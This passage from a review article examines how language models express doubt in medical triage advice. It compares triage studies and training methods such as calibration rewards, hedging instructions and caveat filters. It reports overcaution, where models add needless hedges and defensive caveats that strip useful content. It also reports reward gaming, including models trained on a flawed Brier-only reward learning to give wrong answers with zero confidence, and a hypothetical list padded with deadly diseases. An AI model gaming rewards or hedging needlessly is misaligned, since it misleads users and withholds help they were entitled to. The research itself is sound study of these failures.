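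ChatGPT Health was too cautious about minor illness mainly when it had no test results. For a young man with a three-day sore throat and a slight fever, it advised seeing a doctor within 48 hours in 13 of 16 responses. When the case included a negative strep test and a normal blood count, it always advised staying at home. Across all the cases where home care was the right advice, adding test results raised accuracy from 34% to 95%. People at home seldom have such results, so the lower figure is closer to what they would experience.

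The product's suicide warnings were erratic too. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to a man who had thought about taking pills, but in none of the 16 responses when he also provided normal blood test results, which had no bearing on how much danger he was in.

### How much the answer format matters

OpenAI objected to the method. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said that people normally use ChatGPT Health in conversations where they can answer follow-up questions, whereas the test required one recommendation from one message. Ramaswamy and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argue that real patients leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, so a test with complete information should, if anything, overstate how well the product works in practice.

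Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how the format affected the results by running the 60 cases, without the 16 variations, through six general-purpose models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some runs used the original format, in which the model had to choose a letter and could not ask questions. For others, the researchers rewrote the cases in patients' language and let the models answer either freely or with a single letter. The table shows how many of the 12 responses to each emergency case recommended going to an emergency department immediately. A range means that the two AI judges that scored the free answers disagreed.

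| Emergency case | Original format | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3–6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 | 7–8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Share rated too low | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The free answers were less dangerous than the 50% implies, even though that figure appears to confirm the original result. Every answer counted as an error recommended same-day medical care. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they scored this as "within 24 to 48 hours".

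However, requiring a letter answer sometimes made the models look worse. In an earlier experiment with a different description of an asthma attack, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in only 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 0 runs with a letter and 25 when writing freely. Both Claude models recommended emergency care every time in either format.

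Fraile Navarro and colleagues also dispute the standard. The clinician who checked their results didn't agree that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to an emergency department at once. But that was one clinician's opinion against that of three doctors in the original study. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region, so their results can't show that it gives better advice than Ramaswamy and colleagues found.

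The criticism shows that 52% is not the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health would miss, but the original study still identified two conditions in which it can underestimate the danger. Neither study measured whether patients would reach hospital in time, which depends on what happens after the first reply. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the original team plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health and other consumer tools.

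### Many possibilities, one early conclusion

In some of its errors, ChatGPT Health mentioned a danger but dismissed it too soon. In one asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough. It still recommended waiting for an appointment, on the grounds that the findings didn't prove respiratory failure and he could speak in full sentences.

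Doctors call it premature closure when someone settles on a diagnosis before considering the evidence properly. Other people's opinions can encourage something similar in models. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13.3% of borderline cases when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. The effect was modest, since most of the new recommendations were still medically acceptable and only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care. Li and colleagues warn of premature closure when a patient's question contains too little information, but they didn't measure how often it happens.

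So a model can list too many possibilities and also settle on one too early, because the first fault affects the list and the second affects the advice. For example, it can name twelve causes of a headache, then tell the user to rest their eyes without asking anything that would separate eye strain from carbon monoxide poisoning. The answer appears to consider many causes, but its advice is the same as if eye strain were the only one. Sivanathan and colleagues describe the same problem in models that include the right diagnosis but advise against the test for it.

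The faults can also coexist because models express doubt in the wrong places. In Sadi and colleagues' experiment, more than a third of the hedged answers were right, while three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Changing every answer in the same way doesn't help a model recognize which doubts matter to a particular user. Hedging every answer would cover more of the errors but weaken more of the right answers, and removing every hedge would do the reverse. Lengthening every list of diagnoses catches more dangerous conditions but adds more irrelevant ones.

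Comparisons between studies need some care because short factual questions and open-ended medical ones tend to get different kinds of answer. A model that answers a factual question with "Apache" and no caveat might still write a long, cautious reply to a question about dizziness.

### Three kinds of advice in one reply

Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) give an example of such a reply in *CARE-BENCH*. In May 2026, they asked ChatGPT-5.5, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The answer, nearly 200 words long, first told the user to sit down, avoid driving, sip water and eat something. It then said to call 911 if the dizziness was new or severe or came with any of a dozen other signs, and repeated many of these as warnings from two health organizations. Next, it listed eight common causes in no stated order. It ended with four questions, including whether the user had chest tightness, numbness or slurred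 speech.

Nothing in the reply is bad advice, but a dizzy person has to work out whether to lie down, phone for an ambulance or type an answer. Hua and colleagues argue that the right next step was to ask for the missing information, with brief safety precautions. The reply did ask, but only at the end, and one of its questions mostly repeated the danger signs it had already listed. A shorter version might read:

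> Sit down somewhere safe. If you have chest pain, trouble speaking, or weakness or numbness on one side, call 911 now. If not, does the room seem to spin, or do you feel faint? Have you had anything to eat and drink today?

This keeps the safety-netting but puts it first, since someone having a stroke shouldn't have to answer questions before getting help. It omits some danger signs, and a doctor might want to restore one or two. But it gives the user one thing to do now and a clear reason to do something else.

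Hua and colleagues built 500 cases from medical conversations and consultations to see how often models skip the question. They revealed each patient's information in up to three stages and judged whether the model should, at each stage, ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a routine appointment, or recommend urgent care. They tested 11 models on 269 of these stages, once with only the patient's words and once with an added instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action.

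When the right step was to ask for more information, that was the main action in only 19.0% of replies without the instruction and in 33.5% of replies with it. The most common mistake was to recommend a routine appointment before learning enough to know whether the patient needed one. Models did better when the danger was explicit, and with the instruction they recommended urgent care in 75.8% of the cases that called for it.

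The instruction didn't remove the trade-off between missing illness and recommending unnecessary care. With it, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases, but recommended seeing a professional in 56.9% of the cases that needed only a question or self-care. Gemini Pro made that second mistake in only 14.6% of such cases, but failed to recommend professional care in 63.7% of the cases that needed it. A developer who looked at only one of these error rates could easily choose the wrong model.

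The figures may understate how often the models ask questions. GPT-5.5 had to label each reply with a single action, which is difficult when a reply contains several. In a sample of 120, two human reviewers agreed with its labels 95% and 85% of the time. A length limit may also have affected 14% of the replies given without the instruction, and a reply like the one about dizziness would have lost its questions first.

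Fraile Navarro and colleagues view replies that combine advice with conditions more favorably. In their experiment, 60% of free answers made the level of urgency depend on something the patient would have to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. They consider this a reasonable first turn in a conversation. Both views can be right, because the usefulness of a conditional plan depends on whether the patient can tell which condition applies. A diabetic with a meter can follow "Go to hospital if your blood sugar is above 250", but someone who can barely stand may not be able to work through a dozen danger signs and eight causes.

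### What users do next

Questions and suggested checks help only if the user acts on them. Records of real conversations could partly show whether users do, but the available evidence is mostly about when and why people ask. Hua and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five involved the user's own symptoms or condition. Questions about symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night, when most surgeries are closed and it is harder to check an answer with a doctor. They also cite a 2026 poll in which 41% of Americans who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional.

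None of these figures measures how often people check what a chatbot tells them. Logs can record that a user questioned an answer or came back with a blood sugar reading, but not that they searched the web in another window, asked their partner about headaches or rang a pharmacist. Logs also don't show whether someone who stopped replying went to hospital or went to bed. Researchers could at least use them to measure how often users answer a model's questions, and to check whether users answer more often when the question comes first.

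### Which models these results cover

The studies tested different models, and few of them tested the most capable ones available.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Sadi and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B, Nemotron 3 Super |
| Cerda-Mardini and colleagues | GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3 4B, DeepSeek R1-7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Olmo 3 7B |
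| Li and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-Reasoner |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health |
| Hua and colleagues | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash Lite, Mistral Large 3, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, MedGemma 27B, HuatuoGPT-o1 |

Sadi and colleagues' models are all open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the 75.3% figure doesn't describe ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Most of the models in the probability-word test were small, and the large difference between GPT-5.4 and the rest suggests that small models' results are a poor guide to how the best models perform.

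Somewhat newer models have done better on questions about breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. The models recommended too little urgency in 4.7%, 9.3% and 13.3% of responses, respectively, and too much in 5% to 7%. In the high-risk scenarios, they recommended too little urgency more often, in 8%, 16% and 22% of responses. These rates are far below ChatGPT Health's 52%, but the questions were different, so the gap doesn't measure progress.

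None of these studies includes a GPT-6 model. According to Releasebot, OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026 and released GPT-6.2 to developers in November. It also changed the GPT-6 model that free users get, to make its replies more concise and less flattering. This change could remove the eight unranked causes from an answer about dizziness, or the one sentence about the boiler from an answer about headaches. Someone would have to rerun the tests to find out which.

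## Training and instructing models against both errors

Developers can change how a model expresses doubt through training or through instructions in its prompt. Either method can make the model too confident or too cautious. For example, rewarding only correct answers encourages bluffing, while rewarding a careful tone encourages unhelpful caveats. Most of the training methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to produce answers that score higher.

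### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer should still guess. The researchers asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

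Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions in a test of 100. One answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right. The guesser scores higher, 64 to 60, despite giving 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that most tests of language models reward guessing in this way, so developers who train for high scores are training models to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says the same of several widely cited tests, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

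Kalai and colleagues show that a model would make some errors even if it learned from flawless text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, for example, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Grading explains only why later training doesn't teach the model to admit when it doesn't know a birthday.

One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from Kalai and colleagues in which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is how sure the examiner wants the model to be before it answers. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), so it should abstain, while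 one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6.

This discourages bluffing, but the model can only answer or say "I don't know." The most likely explanation for the evening headache has a 50% chance of being right, so with t at 75% the model would say "I don't know" and not mention the boiler.

### Raters can push either way

Developers also train models on ratings: people or other models compare replies, and the training favors the kind they prefer. If raters mark down hedged replies, models will learn to leave the hedges out. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* states that training on human feedback rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found some support for this in 2024, when they reported a bias against text that expresses uncertainty in datasets of human preferences. That bias would also fit the experiments in which students preferred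 overconfident financial advisers.

A model that rates other models' writing may have the opposite bias. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. They asked models either to polish each paragraph or to revise it to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Two other models scored the results out of 10 and gave GPT-6-astra's revisions an average of 1.22 points more than its polished versions.

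The revisions contained many extra qualifications, so Liao and colleagues had another model remove them, and nothing else, from four models' revisions. The average score fell by 0.82. Two PhD students separately checked 60 of the added qualifications against the full papers. They agreed that 36 gave a careful reader no new information and that 16 were warranted.

The reviewers had reasons to favor narrow claims, since they were asked whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph and couldn't see the rest of the paper. Scores also fell further when more words were removed, so some of the drop may reflect lost content. Liao and colleagues can't tell what in the GPT models' training produced the habit. But a developer who trained a model on scores like these would be rewarding caveats, most of them redundant. Whether raters' preferences explain overconfidence therefore depends on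 who the raters are and what they have been told to look for.

A flat reward for caution would be the simplest way to produce excessive hedging. If a developer adds 0.2 points to any reply that contains a hedge, a model gains them by adding "but I may be wrong" whether it is 99% sure or 50% sure. It scores best by always hedging, so users can't tell from the hedge which answers to check. A useful reward has to make the amount of doubt that scores best depend on how likely the answer is to be wrong.

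### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward of this kind, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reward is

correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. The second part is the Brier score from the section on decision theory, used as a penalty.

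If a model gives eye strain a 70% chance, its expected score for that answer is 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 points when it reports 70% confidence, and 0.45 when it reports 90% or 50%. In general, an answer with probability p, reported honestly, has an expected score of p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 20% chance would therefore score only 0.04 on average. The model scores highest by giving the most likely answer and reporting its true confidence.

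Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence. Small models trained by Tan and colleagues learned to do this. A three-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 answered 0.03% of easy math questions correctly when trained with the Brier penalty alone, compared with 95% when rewarded for correctness alone. Models trained on rewards with this flaw sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

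The size of the penalty matters too. If the penalty doubles, an honest answer earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative whenever p is below 50%, so a model that is 40% sure scores higher by giving up. Tan and colleagues tested this on general-knowledge questions from which they had removed some of the source material.

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
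| Correctness only | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53% | 10% |

The doubled penalty made the model give up mostly on hard questions, including many it could have answered correctly. The same reward reduced accuracy to nearly zero on one set of math questions but did no visible harm on another, so a developer can't rule the problem out by testing on a single set.

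Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that punish overconfidence slightly more than underconfidence, or the reverse. The trained models mostly shifted in the intended direction. A developer might want a medical advisor to err towards underconfidence, but the reward that most strongly discouraged overconfidence cut accuracy on the easier questions in one math dataset from 53% to 33%, even though in theory it gave the model no incentive to answer wrongly.

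### Confidence that stays high

A sound reward can still fail if the model never produces the behavior it rewards. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to answer math questions and state their confidence. Before any calibration training, fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 50%, and confidence clustered at the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones.

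In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the replies it produces. Wang and colleagues prove that training pushes a model towards or away from a confidence value in proportion to how often the model states it. If a model says "30%" once in a thousand replies, even a large reward for saying it has little effect.

Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR reduced its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. But during training, the model got no better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. It had mostly moved the few confidence values it used most often closer to its average accuracy. Between an easier and a harder math test, its accuracy fell by 39 points and its confidence by only about 10. In the final results, though, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 82% across eight math tests, up from 72% for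 the original model.

Wang and colleagues first train the model on a full range of confidence values. They have it answer each question 50 times and relabel the confidence of each answer. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right answers get 70%, halfway between the 40% success rate and 100%, and the wrong ones get 20%, halfway between 40% and 0%. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. It learns to attach low confidence to its wrong answers, but it learns to copy the reasoning only from the right ones. With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error fell from 14.5 points to 8.6 on math, and from 31.2 to 18.2 on general questions, which were not in the training data.

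The same difficulty is probably worse for rare dangers. A model that seldom gives a probability of 30% will hardly ever give one of 0.2%, and training can't reward a model for mentioning the boiler if it never does.

### Several answers with a confidence for each

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR to lists. The model gives a fixed number of different answers, each with its own confidence. Its reward is the number of right answers minus the average of their squared errors:

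reward = right answers − average of (confidence − correctness)²

In one example, an underweight patient has a fever and is coughing up blood. The trained model gave tuberculosis a confidence of 0.4, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.3 each. Suppose that exactly one of the three is the cause, and that these are the true chances. The list then always contains one right answer, so only the penalty varies. The table compares this reply with one that gives tuberculosis 0.9 and the others 0.05 each.

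| Actual cause | Chance | Reward for 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Reward for 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 40% | 0.82 | 0.995 |
| Pneumonia | 30% | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Bronchitis | 30% | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The overconfident reply gains a little when the patient has tuberculosis and loses much more when the patient doesn't. Too much doubt also lowers the score, since stating 0.1 for each disease would earn 0.72 on average.

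Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a collection of patient descriptions in which several diagnoses can count as correct. They compared models trained to give three diagnoses in one reply with models trained to give one. To get three diagnoses from a single-answer model, they had it reply three times.

| Training | Correct diagnoses per set of three | Top answer correct | Calibration error of top answer |
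|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, one answer | 0.62 | 50% | 34 points |
| Correctness only, three answers | 0.79 | 42% | 16 points |
| RLCR, one answer | 0.65 | 55% | 2 points |
| RLCR, three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 1 point |

Training the model to list three diagnoses produced more correct diagnoses but made its top answer less accurate, perhaps partly because the correctness reward is the same wherever the right answer appears in the list. That trade-off is reasonable for a doctor who will test all three, but bad for a user who reads only the first line. RLCR made little difference to the number of correct diagnoses, but it made the model's stated confidence better match how often it was right.

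Simply asking for a list didn't work as well. When asked for three diagnoses in one reply, the single-answer RLCR model averaged only 0.49 correct ones. Even the best model averaged fewer than one correct diagnosis per list, although the scoring counted a diagnosis only if it matched the reference text exactly.

The lists also often implied that no other answer was possible. On the general-knowledge questions with missing source material, the confidences tended to add up to 100%, though fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer. The confidences in the tuberculosis reply also add up to 100%, which gives a patient reading it no reason to suspect a fourth disease.

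### Giving weight to serious harm

None of these rewards accounts for severity. Suppose an advisor can list three causes of the evening headache, and the illustrative chances from earlier are right. If it honestly lists eye strain (50%), tension (39.8%) and dehydration (10%), its average reward is 0.80. If it replaces dehydration with carbon monoxide (0.2%), its average reward is 0.74. Perfect training would therefore teach it to leave out carbon monoxide. A longer list would help in this example, but many dangers are less likely than dozens of harmless explanations.

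A developer could give more credit for catching dangerous causes. In this example, a correct mention of carbon monoxide would need more than about 35 times as much credit as a correct mention of dehydration. Someone would have to set this figure for each condition, based on the harm that a warning could prevent. Mentioning an untreatable disease might deserve less credit than mentioning carbon monoxide poisoning, even if the disease is worse, because an early warning would prevent less harm.

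The training would also need enough dangerous cases. Among 25,000 headaches, a 1 in 500 chance of carbon monoxide poisoning would produce about 50 cases, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a brain tumor would produce two or three. The developer could add more of these cases, but a model trained on the enlarged set will overstate the danger unless the developer corrects for the change. Because real users often never find out what caused their headaches, most of the cases would have to come from medical records or simulations where the cause is known.

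The most obvious way for a model to exploit such a reward is to fill the list with deadly diseases. If correctly mentioning a tumor earns 1,000 points, mentioning one is worth 0.1 points on average even when its probability is 1 in 10,000, and stating a tiny confidence loses almost no points. The model would soon produce a frightening version of the list of twelve causes. Deducting c points for each item listed would limit this. If a correct item earns w points, an item is then worth including only when its probability exceeds c/w, which has the same form as the action threshold for taking a precaution.

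A model could also name "a serious underlying condition", which covers every danger but is too vague to help anyone. The grader would need to require a specific cause. It would also need to check that the model tells the user what to do about it, or the model could get credit for writing "carbon monoxide" without mentioning an alarm.

The weighting can also distort the model's stated confidence. Suppose an error about carbon monoxide counts 100 times as much when the gas is present as when it isn't. If the true chance is 0.2%, the model then minimizes its expected penalty by stating about 17%, because understating the risk is penalized much more heavily than overstating it. To avoid this, the developer should give a claim the same weight whether or not it proves true.

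Tan and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, any sound reward for stated confidence is equivalent to averaging Kalai and colleagues' scheme over many values of t, with weights the developer can choose. RLCR spreads the weight across the whole range. If a developer instead spread the same total weight evenly over values below 1%, the difference in reward between stating 0% for carbon monoxide and stating 0.2% would be 50 times as large. That is still only 0.0002 points, so the developer would have to scale up the reward for the difference to affect training. Tan and colleagues didn't test a reward of this kind, or any that depends on severity.

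### Putting confidence into words

Most users want confidence expressed in words rather than decimals. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models in two stages, first to state their confidence honestly as a number and then to express it in natural language. Their goal was what they call faithful calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how consistently it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

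During training, the model writes several replies to each question and gives a confidence level for every sentence. It also predicts how well those confidence levels match its own consistency. Among the replies with a better-than-average match, training most strongly reinforces those where this prediction was accurate. This extra signal is called metacognitive feedback because it concerns the model's judgment of its own performance.

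They scored the results from 0 to 1 across ten datasets. The scores below are for numerical confidence, except those for the prompting method, which produces hedges in words.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Special prompting (MetaFaith) | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the feedback | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Reinforcement learning with the feedback | 0.83 | 0.84 |

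Without the feedback, Qwen's training on one set of questions didn't carry over to many of the other sets. The training worked well on all ten sets when the feedback was included, and neither model became less accurate. Another model then rewrote the replies with suitable hedges, and the scores barely changed.

The weakness of this approach is that a model can be consistently wrong. On Swoopes and colleagues' riddle about three girls, for example, a faithfully calibrated model would state the usual wrong answer with high confidence. Liu and colleagues also included accuracy and ordinary calibration in the reward, but gave faithfulness priority.

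In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) correct a model's wording without retraining it. Their system estimates how confident a reply is, then adjusts that estimate using the model's record on past questions. It looks up five phrases that convey roughly that level of confidence, and another model uses them to rewrite the reply. Because readers disagree about what "probably" means, the phrase list stores a range of interpretations for each phrase instead of a single percentage.

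This reduced calibration error by up to 58%, and reduced by up to 66% a measure of how surprised readers would be to learn the truth. The gains varied widely. With the simplest way of estimating confidence, the second measure improved by an average of only 11% on one multiple-choice test. The method did better than simply telling the model to hedge. But neither this system nor Liu and colleagues' rewriting stage is designed to add an explanation that the original reply left out, so a reply that gives eye strain as the cause will be revised only to give it as the probable cause.

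### Telling a model to hedge

Instructions are the easiest method, and many companies already use them for legal reasons. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added an instruction to avoid definite claims and use words such as "may" and "might" to 40 requests for explanations, advice and analysis. GPT-4o compared each hedged reply with an ordinary one and rated how thoroughly it covered the topic.

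The instruction cut the ratings by 26.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B, although it didn't mention length or detail. GPT-4o preferred the ordinary reply in 95% of Llama's comparisons and all of Qwen's. Similar losses appeared when the researchers banned commas or the word "the", which suggests that GPT-4o wasn't just mistaking tentative wording for thin content. In those tests, the restricted replies kept only about half of the facts in the ordinary ones.

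The models could still write full answers. When they answered freely and then rewrote the reply without commas or "the", Llama kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when the ban applied from the start. Qwen kept 59%, compared with 13%. The researchers didn't repeat this test with an instruction to hedge, but the result suggests letting a model finish its answer before adding the doubt, as both rewriting systems do.

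A developer could easily miss the damage. When a judge model rated Llama's restricted replies on their own, the ratings fell by only 3.5%, compared with 23.4% when it rated them side by side with the unrestricted ones. A user would miss it too, because they see only one reply and can't tell what the instruction removed. Both models in the hedging test date from 2024, so newer ones may handle the instruction better.

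Newer models can hedge too much even when no one tells them to hedge. In Liao and colleagues' study, GPT-6-astra was asked to make paragraphs hold up under peer review, and it added 1.3 unsupported qualifications per 100 words to those that analyzed results. The original paragraphs had 0.04 per 100 words. Asking for scientific accuracy, with no mention of reviewers, had about 80% as much effect. When the researchers asked only for polishing, the extra qualifications disappeared.

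Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked 58 claims against the full papers, mostly claims that GPT-6-astra seemed to have retracted. They agreed that it had changed 48 of them, and that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 unnecessary. So an instruction to check the claims can correct overstatement and add useless caveats in the same paragraph, and a blanket ban on caveats would remove the corrections along with the useless caveats.

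### Removing needless caveats

Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, tried to remove only the useless caveats. When GPT-6.1 Sol expanded 25 short business drafts into reports of about 500 words without the harness, it added 59 defensive statements. For example, one draft set a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five. The report added that delivering the technology wouldn't prove that the project had met its objectives, though nobody had claimed it would.

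| Method | Defensive statements added | Unsupported facts | Original claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 59 | 2 | 80% |
| "Avoid defensive writing" | 7 | 51 | 78% |
| Separate reviewer, filter and writer | 2 | 0 | 93% |

The plain prohibition removed most of the caveats, but the reports then contained far more invented facts. Telling the writer which objections were unlikely to matter didn't work either. In one case, it answered an objection after being told that only 10% of readers would raise it. Chang concludes that the writer shouldn't see weak objections at all.

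In Chang's system, one copy of the model lists possible objections and another estimates how likely an ordinary reader is to raise each. A third copy writes the report and, by default, sees only the objections with at least about a 50% chance of being raised. A simpler method did about as well in an earlier test. When Chang told the writer that it needn't consider doubts or claims that weren't in the draft, it added one defensive statement and kept 96% of the original claims. But the full system can still let in useful objections.

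Either method could be dangerous in an advisor. Someone who blames their headaches on a screen is unlikely to ask about the boiler, so a filter based on what readers would ask would remove a warning about carbon monoxide. An instruction to ignore doubts the user didn't raise would have the same effect. A filter for advice would have to keep the caveats that could change what the user should do, including warnings about unlikely dangers when the harm is great enough. Business reports seldom contain such warnings, so Chang's experiment couldn't show whether the filter would remove them.

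### Which methods people have tested

Puri, Tan and Wang, each with colleagues, scored their models automatically against known answers. Chang used another model to count the defensive statements. Yeh and colleagues used three models in place of readers, after comparing the models' judgments with people's. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had ten people rate replies without knowing which were restricted, and the ratings confirmed the loss of content. But these people rated only the replies restricted by bans on punctuation and words, so the result for hedging depends on GPT-4o.

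Liu and colleagues asked people to compare their system's hedges with those of an earlier training method. People preferred the new hedges in at least 95% of the comparisons for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability. This shows that people liked the wording, but not that they relied on the right answers more often.

Liao and colleagues had four PhD students read paragraphs that GPT-6-astra had either polished or revised for reviewers. The students rated the revised paragraphs harder to read (5.05 versus 5.75 out of 7 for ease) and less certain in tone (3.38 versus 4.35 out of 5). They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the caveats made the paragraphs harder to read without any measured loss of understanding. However, with four expert readers and easy questions, the study could hardly have detected such a loss.

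In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Neil Band, Xuechen Li, Tengyu Ma and Tatsunori Hashimoto came closest to training for what users need. Their model writes a passage with statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of", and a simulated reader uses the passage to forecast the answers to related questions. Training rewards the model when those forecasts are well calibrated. Llama 2 7B trained this way led to better-calibrated forecasts than models trained for factual accuracy, with about the same accuracy. The researchers tested it with both human and simulated readers.

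This reward could teach a model to mention an alternative, because a reader who has never heard of one can't forecast it well. But the model gains nothing by mentioning the boiler if none of the developer's questions concern it. Even if one does, ordinary scoring barely distinguishes a reader who says 0% from one who says 0.2%. A developer who cared about carbon monoxide might do better to ask readers whether they would buy an alarm.
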